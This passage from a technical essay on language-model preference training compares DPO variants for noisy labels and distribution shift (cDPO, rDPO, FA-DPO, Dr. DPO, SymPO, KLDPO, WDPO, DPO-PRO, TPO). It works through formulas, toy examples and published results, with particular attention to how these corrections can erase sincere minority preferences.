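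Resampling has no such effect when there is one shared reward $r$ that the model can represent. Then $P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, and setting $\hat r = r$ makes the two sides of the equation match for every pair, whatever the weights $D$. Changing the weights affects how precisely each reward gap can be estimated from a finite dataset, but it does not move the optimum as long as comparisons still link all the answers. If the model is too simple to represent $r$, resampling can move the optimum, because the model has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others.

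Flipping every label with the same probability $\varepsilon$ doesn't reorder the answers either, because it changes each Borda count from $B(y)$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)B(y)$, which only moves the counts closer together.

If a developer retrains on a new batch and the ranking of two answers reverses, the developer might therefore conclude that users have changed their minds, when a newer language model has only written more answers of a third kind. The developer can check this by looking at the direct comparisons between the two answers. In the example, 49.8% of people pick answer 1 over answer 2 both before and after the reversal.

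## Methods built for wrong labels

Uniform label flips don't change how the answers rank, so ordinary training with unlimited data would still learn which answer people prefer. With limited data, flips make the differences between answers harder to detect, and a large model can memorise individual mistakes. Several methods try to prevent these problems, each with a different assumption about which labels are wrong.

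### What ten points of noise cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels damage plain DPO. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They then counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the model it started from.

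Adding ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still improved the model on balance at 45% noise. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and the trained model lost more often than it won.

Gao and colleagues tested three sources of wrong labels, which were random flips, choice randomness (which they call stochastic noise) and the errors of an imprecise reward model. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in true reward helped against choice randomness and reward-model errors, which cluster on close pairs, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common on easy pairs. The filter used the true rewards, which no developer has. Two standard ways of restraining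 training, a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model and more dropout, generally didn't help.

Label noise can also have very little effect. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed plain DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. In their mathematical model, prompts form two clusters that determine the right answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is close to 50%, then rises roughly linearly to one half. In harder cases, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That factor is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%, which fits the steepening losses that Gao and colleagues measured.

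Im and Li checked this by training Llama models on statements that express or reject some trait, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy withstood higher rates of flipped labels when a trait's two kinds of statement lay further apart in the model's internal representation. But the theory allows only two possible answers, each a single token long, so it fits yes-or-no questions better than comparisons of long answers.

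### Softening the target

The oldest of these corrections for DPO is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed in 2023. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$. If the label is wrong, the loss should have been $\ell(-m)$. cDPO mixes the two according to an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

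cDPO uses label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. It lowers a pair's weight in the gradient from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero when the margin $m$ is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%. On a pair with a single label, plain DPO would keep widening the margin forever, but cDPO stops at this value, which limits the harm a memorised mistake can do.

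Flips pull the recorded shares towards 50%, and smoothing pulls them further in that direction instead of undoing the flips. In world A, everyone prefers the short answer and 70% of labels record that preference, but cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ fits a share of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$.

In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) found that cDPO scored below DPO at every level of added label noise in both of their datasets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences and, separately, on GPT-4-Turbo's, after reversing 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers on the MT-Bench test. With 25% of the human labels reversed, cDPO scored 6.28 and DPO scored 6.73. Tuning $\beta$ at the 5% level improved both methods, but DPO still scored higher.

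DPO itself scored 6.72 on the unaltered human labels and 6.58 with 75% of them reversed. On GPT-4-Turbo's labels, the two scores were 6.99 and 6.98. Reversing the labels barely lowered the scores, so a correction had little performance to recover. The experiment is a good reason not to use smoothing by default, but it is weak evidence about whether smoothing helps when noise substantially lowers performance.

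### Subtracting the expected flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that is right on average even though some labels are wrong. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), can be derived by trying a loss of the form $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$ and choosing $a$ and $b$. Let $m$ be the margin under the true label. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is right, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed, which swaps $m$ and $-m$. The average loss is therefore

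$$\big[a(1-\varepsilon) + b\,\varepsilon\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[b(1-\varepsilon) + a\,\varepsilon\big]\,\ell(-m)$$

To match the loss on clean labels, the first bracket must equal 1 and the second must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss differs from cDPO's only in a minus sign and the division by $1-2\varepsilon$. The minus sign subtracts the average contribution of flipped labels, whereas cDPO adds a term of the same size.

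If $s$ is the recorded share of labels for an answer and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the corrected share is $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the correction multiplies any random error in $s$ by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With 1,000 labels, a recorded share of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which rises to 3.6 points after correction for a 30% flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained model's parameters grows by the same factor, so rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. The neatest version of the proof covers models in which only the last layer is trained, and it requires the starting model's answers to be varied enough.

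The method assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that the developer knows it. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. So 0.1 is a useful setting, but it isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The held-out labels contain the same mistakes and minority tastes as the training labels, so cross-validation would give the same rate in worlds A and B.

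rDPO did very well in the paper's main test. GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward and 40% of the training labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. On the Helpful-Harmless data, with no added flips, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model on the flipped film-review labels. It raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

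Later results are less favourable to rDPO. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels at random and gave rDPO the true flip rate, as the theory requires. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, rDPO had a win rate of 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for DPO.

The gradient suggests one possible reason. rDPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which never reaches zero. At a flip rate of 30%, the second term adds 0.75 to every pair's weight, however well the model already fits the pair. The guarantee holds for the average over possible flips, while a developer has only one set of them. Across many similar pairs, the updates from right and wrong labels balance at the right answer. But most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a model large enough to fit each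 pair separately can keep widening every margin, including those for wrong labels.

### A flip rate for each pair

A uniform flip rate is convenient but implausible, since people probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the rate vary. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), keeps the ordinary loss but changes the prediction that goes into it. If the model's probability for the recorded choice is $p = \sigma(m)$ and the pair's flip rate is $\varepsilon_x$, the chance of seeing that label is

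$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this chance. A small logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, how probable the language model finds them, and the rewards that the model implies for them. Training starts with a warm-up phase for this regression, and then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

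The weights are very different from rDPO's. With $\varepsilon_x = 0.3$, a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.95 under DPO. The weight is zero at $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ and negative above 0.5, where the method trains on the reversed label.

In the paper's tests, an artificial model computed a flip probability for each pair from features of this kind, and the researchers reversed the labels of all pairs that scored above 0.8. They let FA-DPO use only the length features, so that it could model the noise only imperfectly. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, the accuracy of a small Pythia model trained with DPO fell from 68.2% to 51.9%. With FA-DPO it fell only from 73.1% to 70.8%. With rDPO, which wrongly assumed a uniform flip rate, it fell to 47.7%. This setting favoured FA-DPO, because a regression can learn flips that follow a rule far more easily than scattered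 human mistakes.

DPO's win rate against the starting model fell only from 67.0% to 64.4% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, a much smaller drop than in its accuracy. As on MT-Bench, the quality of the generated answers was a poor indicator of how much the flipped labels had distorted what the model learned.

FA-DPO doesn't require the developer to specify a flip rate, but it can't infer one from the labels alone, because they fit world A and world B equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges to the correct flip rates if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, and that the model learns the correct preferences if the flip rates are already correct. In practice the method has to learn both at once. It separates errors from tastes by assuming that errors depend on the chosen features. Length is a risky feature to choose, because Zhang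 and colleagues traced about four in ten of the disagreements they examined to it. If people differ over how long an answer should be, the regression can learn a high flip rate for the pairs on which they differ.

### Discounting pairs with high loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating flip rates. Their method, Dr. DPO (short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO"), replaces the average loss with

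$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')\big]$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature. Compared with plain DPO, this multiplies each pair's influence by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. At the default temperature of 1, the factor is proportional to the probability that the model itself gives to the recorded choice. The method assumes, in effect, that labels the model finds improbable are probably wrong.

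Dr. DPO minimises a soft minimum of the losses, which gives less weight to pairs with high loss. Distributionally robust training, from which it takes its name, normally gives those pairs more weight, because it prepares a model for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Wu and colleagues also describe their weights as a worst case, but their objective uses the distribution under which the recorded labels are most likely, which is the most favourable case for the model. In their toy example, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0, so the ordinary average is 0.55. At a temperature of 0.1, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17, whereas a worst-case version would give 0.93.

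Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Helpful-Harmless data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When they flipped 40% of the labels, accuracy was 58.8% for Dr. DPO and 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 61.7% of the time, against 49.0% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.7% without the added flips, so chance probably affects the win rates a good deal. The best temperature fell as noise rose, but Wu and colleagues recommend 1 as a default.

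Dr. DPO was also more accurate than DPO when no labels were deliberately flipped, at 66.2% versus 63.6%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original dataset contains label noise. Differing preferences could produce the same gain, because a model that favors the majority's preferences more strongly can predict held-out labels better even if the minority's labels are all sincere.

Discounting improbable labels works only if the model learns the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) used simulated robots to test a related method, which looks for labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. When errors depended on features of the clips, such as how similar two clips were, a learner with no protection against noise beat this method in most settings.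 This is probably because a reward model can learn a systematic error like any other pattern, after which the wrong labels no longer conflict with its predictions.

### Losses that cancel the flips

Nishimori and colleagues reach almost the same place as Dr. DPO by a different route. They call a loss $\ell_s$ symmetric if $\ell_s(m) + \ell_s(-m)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every margin. Under a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the average loss is then

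$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_s(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \varepsilon K$$

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is the same at every margin $m$. With a symmetric loss, randomly flipped labels shrink the expected loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the flip rate, provided it is below 50% and doesn't depend on the pair. The logistic loss in DPO is not symmetric, because the sum is 1.4 at a margin of 0 and 3.1 at a margin of 3. The sigmoid loss, $\ell_s(m) = \sigma(-m)$, is symmetric because the sum is always 1. Nishimori and colleagues call training with symmetric losses symmetric preference optimization (SymPO).

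The theory also covers errors that mostly favour one side, such as the answer shown first, because randomly swapping the order evens them out. It doesn't cover one of the paper's motivating examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. When GPT-3.5's answer is better, that annotator's error rate is 100%, which exceeds the theory's 50% limit.

With 40% of UltraFeedback's preference labels flipped at random, the sigmoid loss gave a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. Without added flips, the win rates were 63.3% for the sigmoid loss and 60.3% for DPO. In a simpler test, a reward model learned from noisy comparisons to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels flipped, it was right 68.8% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss.

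Symmetric losses preserve the ranking of answers but lose the size of the gaps between them. Dr. DPO has the same limitation at its default temperature, where its loss is $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the average of $\sigma(-m)$, which is what SymPO does with the sigmoid loss. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, apart from details such as the averaging over batches.

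### What correction does to a 70/30 split

In the example with short and long answers, correcting the 70% share for an assumed flip rate of 0.3 gives $(0.7-0.3)/0.4 = 100\%$. This is correct in world A, but in world B it leaves out the 30% of people who prefer long answers. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 instead gives $(0.7-0.2)/0.6 = 83\%$, which is too low in world A and leaves out nearly half of the minority in world B.

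The table shows the share that each method would fit with unlimited labels, whether in world A, B or C.

| Method | Setting | Fitted share preferring the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 70% |
| cDPO | Flip rate 0.3 | 58% |
| rDPO | Flip rate 0.2 | 83% |
| rDPO | Flip rate 0.3 | 100% |
| FA-DPO | Learned flip rate, if below 0.5 | Anywhere from 70% to 100% |
| Dr. DPO | Temperature 2 | 84% |
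| Dr. DPO | Temperature 1 or lower | 100% |
| SymPO (sigmoid loss) | None | 100% |

Dr. DPO reaches 100% without any flip rate because its weights depend on the model's predictions, and training on the reweighted labels makes those predictions more extreme. Suppose the model has learned the recorded split and gives the short answer a probability of 70%. At the default temperature, labels for the short answer then get a weight of 1.21 and labels for the long answer 0.52, so the reweighted split is 84/16. Once the model fits that split, the next one is 93/7, then 97/3. Sincere minority choices and misclicks both lose weight, because both contradict what the model has learned from the majority and therefore have a high loss. Even a 49% minority would eventually lose all its influence, although real training normally stops well before that point.

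Gao and colleagues collect published estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark are noisy, meaning they disagree with a reference such as an expert's choice. Some of those disagreements must be differences in taste, so a developer who enters such a figure into rDPO as the flip rate wrongly treats them as errors.

Im and Li's advice carries a similar risk. They suggest measuring how far apart preferred and rejected answers lie in the model's internal representation, and switching to a robust method such as Dr. DPO if the distance is small. With a 70/30 split, the distance between the average preferred answer and the average rejected one is 40% of the distance between a short answer and a long one. The distance is the same whether the 30% are labeling errors or real preferences, so a developer in world B who follows this advice could choose a method that erases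 the minority's preferences.

None of these methods repairs a distribution shift, because they only reinterpret or reweight the labels in the dataset. In world C, DPO's 70% is already 40 points above the share among future users, and rDPO with a flip rate of 0.2 widens the gap to 53 points. Dr. DPO gives the least weight to the annotators who most resemble the future users, whereas methods built for shift usually do the opposite and give more weight to pairs with high loss. cDPO moves towards the right value only because it moves every share towards 50%. If the shift is in the prompts or answers, the dataset may have no labels for the cases that matter, and changing the flip rate cannot supply them.

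### The case for correcting anyway

The harm rDPO does in world B arguably comes from a wrong flip rate rather than from the method, since its derivation doesn't require people to agree. In world E, which has both errors and differing tastes, rDPO with the right rate recovers the true 75/25 split. A developer in world B who measured errors on items with known answers would find none and set the rate to zero, which reduces rDPO to plain DPO. This is a strong defense of rDPO, but it doesn't apply to SymPO, which has no rate to set. Dr. DPO has only its temperature, and raising it far enough to protect the minority turns the method back into DPO.

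Another reply is that plain DPO hardly serves the minority either. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the long answer about once for every 4,800 short ones. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 reduces that to about once in ten million, a change no user would notice. The correction also keeps the majority's answer first as long as the flip rate is below one half. I think this reply is largely right for a product with a single default answer. But the correction does harm when someone uses the model to find out where people disagree, or how strongly to favour one answer, because the model then shows near-unanimity where people were split 70/30.

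On factual questions, a developer may want to overrule the minority. If 30% of annotators pick "Jacob Zuma" because they don't follow South African politics, their choice doesn't reflect a preference that the method should preserve. But the methods depend on the majority being right. If 60% of annotators pick the wrong name, correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 raises that name's share to 67%, and SymPO and Dr. DPO at its default temperature raise it to 100%.

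## Methods built for distribution shift

Dr. DPO and SymPO favor what the model has learned from the majority of labels. Methods for distribution shift instead train the model to do better on the kinds of comparison it predicts badly, because these may be rare in the training data but common after deployment.

Most of them use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, while DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$:

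$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(m)\big]$$

As before, $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$. If the deployment distribution lies inside the set, the average loss on it can't exceed the worst case that training minimised, but there is no guarantee if it lies outside.

The choice of set therefore determines which shifts the method covers. Suppose a dataset contains comparisons about cooking and programming. A set that allows changes only in how often each recorded comparison occurs covers a product whose users mostly ask about programming, but not one whose users ask legal questions, because the dataset contains none. A set that includes slightly altered comparisons also covers rephrased programming questions. A set that allows changes only in the labels covers users who would judge the recorded answers differently, but not users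 who ask different questions. The radius of the set is the largest permitted distance from the training data.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, built two robust versions of DPO. The first, KLDPO, limits the KL divergence between the reweighted dataset and the original. The worst case in such a set gives comparison $i$ the weight

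$$w_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\tau)$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss and the temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows. At each step the algorithm computes the losses, turns them into weights and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. The temperatures in the tests ranged from 0.1 down to 0.005. At 0.1, a comparison's weight doubles with every 0.07 of extra loss, so a few hard comparisons can dominate each batch once training has spread the losses out.

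Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measure distance by total variation instead, so the radius is the share of the total weight that can move. The worst case moves this share from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the single comparison with the highest. In a batch of 64 with a radius of 0.2, the 12 comparisons with the lowest loss lose all their weight, and the one with the highest loss gets nearly 14 times its usual weight.

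Mandal and colleagues apply this to reward models, DPO and the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. That last step uses no labels, so there the method gives more weight to prompts on which the current model's answers earn the least reward. Their stated aim is to protect against unfamiliar prompts, but for reward models and DPO the method weights whole comparisons, including any wrong labels.

Robust training improved the reward models only slightly. After training on 400,000 comparisons, the standard model averaged 72.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with an agreed better answer, and the best robust model, with a radius of 0.2, averaged 72.9%. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat pairs. The average dropped to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4%, worse than guessing, at a radius of 1. At that radius, the worst-case weighting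 can place a batch's entire weight on a single comparison.

Robust DPO tolerated larger radii. Its accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons, which came from outside the training dataset, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. But accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training dataset also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1. Protection against shift can't explain this second gain, because those comparisons involved no shift. Hard comparisons have larger gradients, so the robust version may have learned more in the same number of steps.

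### Moving the comparisons

Xu and colleagues' second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Replacing a comparison with a very similar one costs little, even if the dataset doesn't contain the replacement. Finding the exact worst case is impractical for a language model, so WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

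$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_z\,\ell\rVert^2}$$

Here $z$ is the numerical representation of a comparison, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with small changes in $z$. In the simple linear model of *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, this kind of penalty grows with the trained model's distance from the reference model, so WDPO acts partly as an extra restraint on training.

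Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO and WDPO against DPO by changing the reward function that produced the labels. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then moved the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences and much worse far from them, while the other two stayed stable. In another, they trained small Llama models on equal mixtures of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training.

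A third experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general benchmarks. Replacing DPO with KLDPO at a temperature of 0.01 raised the score for following instructions from 62% to 75% and for mathematics from 3% to 22%, but lowered the score for multi-step reasoning from 44% to 36%. The DPO baseline looks weak, because DPO scored about 75% and 20% on the first two benchmarks when Jian and Yang ran it on the same base model.

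These experiments can't show how the methods cope with labeling mistakes, because reward functions supplied all the labels and none were flipped. In the benchmark experiment, each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers, so even high-loss pairs had trustworthy labels.

Sahu and Wells (2026) proved in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that halving the error in the model's parameters takes four times as much data with KLDPO or WDPO, the same as with DPO. Xu and colleagues' earlier bounds had put the figure at 16 times for the two robust methods, but that higher figure came from their proof rather than from the methods.

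### Changing only the labels

Kim and colleagues object that sets covering whole comparisons make a model prepare for very unlikely prompts and answers. Their DPO-PRO leaves the prompts and answers alone and changes only the preference probability. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the chance that people prefer the first answer, which could come from several votes or from an AI judge. The true probability $p$ may then be anything that satisfies

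$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The worst case is whichever end of this range contradicts the model more. For a recorded 70% and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the range runs from 56% to 84%. The range is widest when opinion is evenly divided and shrinks to a point when $q$ is 0 or 1. With one yes-or-no label per pair, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest softening such labels first, for example from 1 to 0.9, which makes the method closely related to cDPO.

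In the main test of DPO-PRO, a reward model judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the dataset's chosen answers. Without added noise, the best version of DPO-PRO won 32.6% of the time and DPO won 29.8%. When the researchers reversed the preference probabilities at a rate of 30%, DPO-PRO won at most 27.8%, against 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO, although the researchers claim that DPO-PRO led at every noise level. At a rate of 60%, DPO-PRO led with 24.1%, against 21.8% for DPO. When more than half of the preferences are reversed, most of the data favor the wrong answer, so a method that learns less from them does less harm.

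In a second test, models wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal-health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% to 63.9% when the researchers added 30% noise. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped that much, so the result is probably unstable.

Jian and Yang's TPO combines three sets, each with its own radius. The first covers the mix of groups, and the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The second covers prompts. For each comparison, the algorithm slightly changes the prompt's numerical representation to increase the loss, then trains on the changed version. The third covers labels and allows up to a fraction $r$ of them to flip.

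The label part has a simple solution. For any margin, $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, so flipping a fraction $s$ of the labels on a pair adds $s \cdot m$ to the expected loss. If the margin is positive, the worst case flips as many as it can. If it is negative, flipping would lower the loss, so the worst case flips none. The result is

$$\ell(m) + r\,\max(m, 0)$$

For $r$ between 0 and one half, the minimum lies where $\sigma(-m) = r$, at a margin of

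$$m^\star = \log\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The target is 4.6 for a radius of 0.01, 2.2 for a radius of 0.1, and 0 for a radius of one half or more. cDPO has the same target, with the flip rate in place of the radius, and the two losses are identical for positive margins. The penalty that Jian and Yang derive to protect against shift is thus almost the same as a correction for label noise.

In Jian and Yang's tests with simulated shifts, TPO had the highest average accuracy in every setting. However, TPO keeps the answers fixed, so it doesn't directly protect against unfamiliar answers. These harmed LeVine and colleagues' reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did.

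### The same pair, opposite weights

A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127, and a pair with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.127, exactly 2 higher. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO gives the second pair $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the first. Dr. DPO gives it $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times the weight, because its formula has a minus sign in front of the loss.

A pair's influence depends on both its weight and its DPO gradient, which is already larger for pairs that contradict the model. The table shows the product of the two effects. Its last column assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, and that the model has a margin of −2 on those and 2 on the rest.

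| Method | Weight of the second pair relative to the first | Total pull relative to the first | Share of the total pull that comes from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, temperature 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 10% |
| DPO | 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 86% |

The second pair might be a mistake by an annotator who picked "Jacob Zuma", the sincere choice of someone who likes long answers, or a legal question of a kind that the training data hardly cover. A mistake should get less weight and a poorly covered question should get more, while a sincere choice requires finding out who made it. The loss is 2.127 in all three cases, so a formula that uses only the loss treats them the same way.

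Researchers outside preference learning have also used both approaches, optimizing for either the worst or the least bad distribution in a set. Like Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the least bad one, on the grounds that examples with a high loss are more likely to have wrong labels.

Experiments confirm that mistakes can damage DRO. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Two versions of DRO were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served demographic group, which DRO is meant to help. After the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen for their high loss, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO got much worse, while ordinary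 training got only slightly worse.

A method that trains only on the worst-fitting part of the data can end up training mostly on wrong labels. If 20% of all labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, two thirds of the labels in the worst-fitting 30% are wrong.

### Limiting the damage

One precaution is to cap the weights. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* ran KLDPO at a temperature of 0.05 with a maximum weight of 10, which a pair reaches when its loss is only 0.12 above the batch average. The cap prevents a single pair from dominating training, but many high-loss pairs can still dominate it together. In the example with 10% wrong labels, every wrongly labeled pair would reach the cap, while the weight of each correctly labeled pair would fall to about 0.02. The wrong labels would then carry 98% of the total weight. Training would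 shrink the margins, and the model would learn less from both correct and wrong labels.

The paper's results are consistent with this. The researchers trained a simple model on 160,000 Reddit comparisons and used KL divergence to measure how far each method ended up from DPO trained on clean labels. Without any wrong labels, the distance was 0.089 for KLDPO and 0.096 for WDPO. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random, these distances barely changed, rising to 0.096 and 0.098, while plain DPO moved only 0.041. By this measure, switching to either robust method changed the model more than the flipped labels changed plain DPO.

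A small radius limits the damage more predictably. With total variation, the share of weight on wrong labels can rise by no more than the radius, so a radius of 0.1 can raise it from 10% to 20% at most. A small radius also limits the protection. Annotators and users in world C are 40 points apart, so the set needs a radius of at least 0.4 to include the users. At a radius of 0.4, Mandal and colleagues' reward model lost 11 points.

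Zhai and colleagues discard a fixed fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest loss, and apply DRO to the rest. This made DRO more accurate and more stable on tabular, image and text data. It works if wrongly labeled examples have higher losses than examples from underrepresented groups. If their losses are similar, trimming also removes examples from the groups that DRO should protect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) begins a formal study of DRO on contaminated data and gives guarantees on the error.

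A more structured set can help because it reweights labels together. Suppose a dataset has ten labels for each prompt, and the worst case can reweight only whole prompts. If the model has a margin of 2 on nine of a prompt's labels and −2 on one stray label, the prompt's average loss is 0.2 higher than that of a prompt with no stray label. At a temperature of 1, its weight is then only 1.2 times as large. If the model instead contradicts nine of the ten labels, the prompt gets about six times the weight of one with no stray label. Averaging therefore gives most of the extra weight to prompts where the model is wrong about most people.

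Most preference datasets have one or two labels per prompt, so a developer would have to average over topics or groups of users instead. The method can then protect only against shifts between those categories. Averaging also can't separate mistakes from minority tastes that are spread evenly over the prompts, because each raises all the averages equally.

Restricting the set to labels doesn't remove the problem either. With a label radius of 0.1, TPO reduces the pull of the pair with a margin of 2 from 0.12 to 0.02 but leaves the contradicting pair's pull at 0.88, so the correctly labeled pair offsets less of the wrong label's effect.

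### Collecting fresh labels

Instead of guarding against many possible deployments, a developer can retrain on labels from the actual one, using the users' own prompts, the current model's answers and annotators who resemble the users. Leaving out any of these keeps the corresponding shift. For example, if the old annotators judge the new answers, the developer still doesn't learn what a different population of users wants.

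Kim and colleagues note that iterative DPO repeatedly trains on new prompts and answers. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the reward model recovered after each new batch, which is evidence that retraining on fresh labels repairs a shift, although it doesn't show that fresh labels work better than a robust method with the same budget.

Sahu and Wells's version, DRO-REBEL, needs no new human labels during training. It builds on an algorithm that samples two answers from the current model and uses a reward model to estimate the difference in their rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the change in the two answers' relative log-probability is proportional to that difference. DRO-REBEL makes this update robust by reweighting the examples or adding a gradient penalty. In tests that included two of Xu and colleagues' benchmarks, it outperformed earlier robust methods. But sampling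 fresh answers only partly solves the problem, because the old reward model may score those answers wrongly.

A small human sample can be more useful than a carefully chosen radius. In world C, 25 labels from users would give an estimate of about 30% for the share preferring the short answer, with a standard error of 9 points. That is more than four standard errors from the 70% in the training data. The sample also shows the direction of the shift, which a radius can't. A real product needs such a sample for each important type of prompt, and new samples as the model and its users change.

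Fresh labels can't distinguish world A from world B, because in both, users would produce the same 70/30 split as the annotators. The developer would learn that there is no shift, and so no reason to give hard pairs extra weight, but not whether the 30% are errors.

### Why a guard doesn't choose between people

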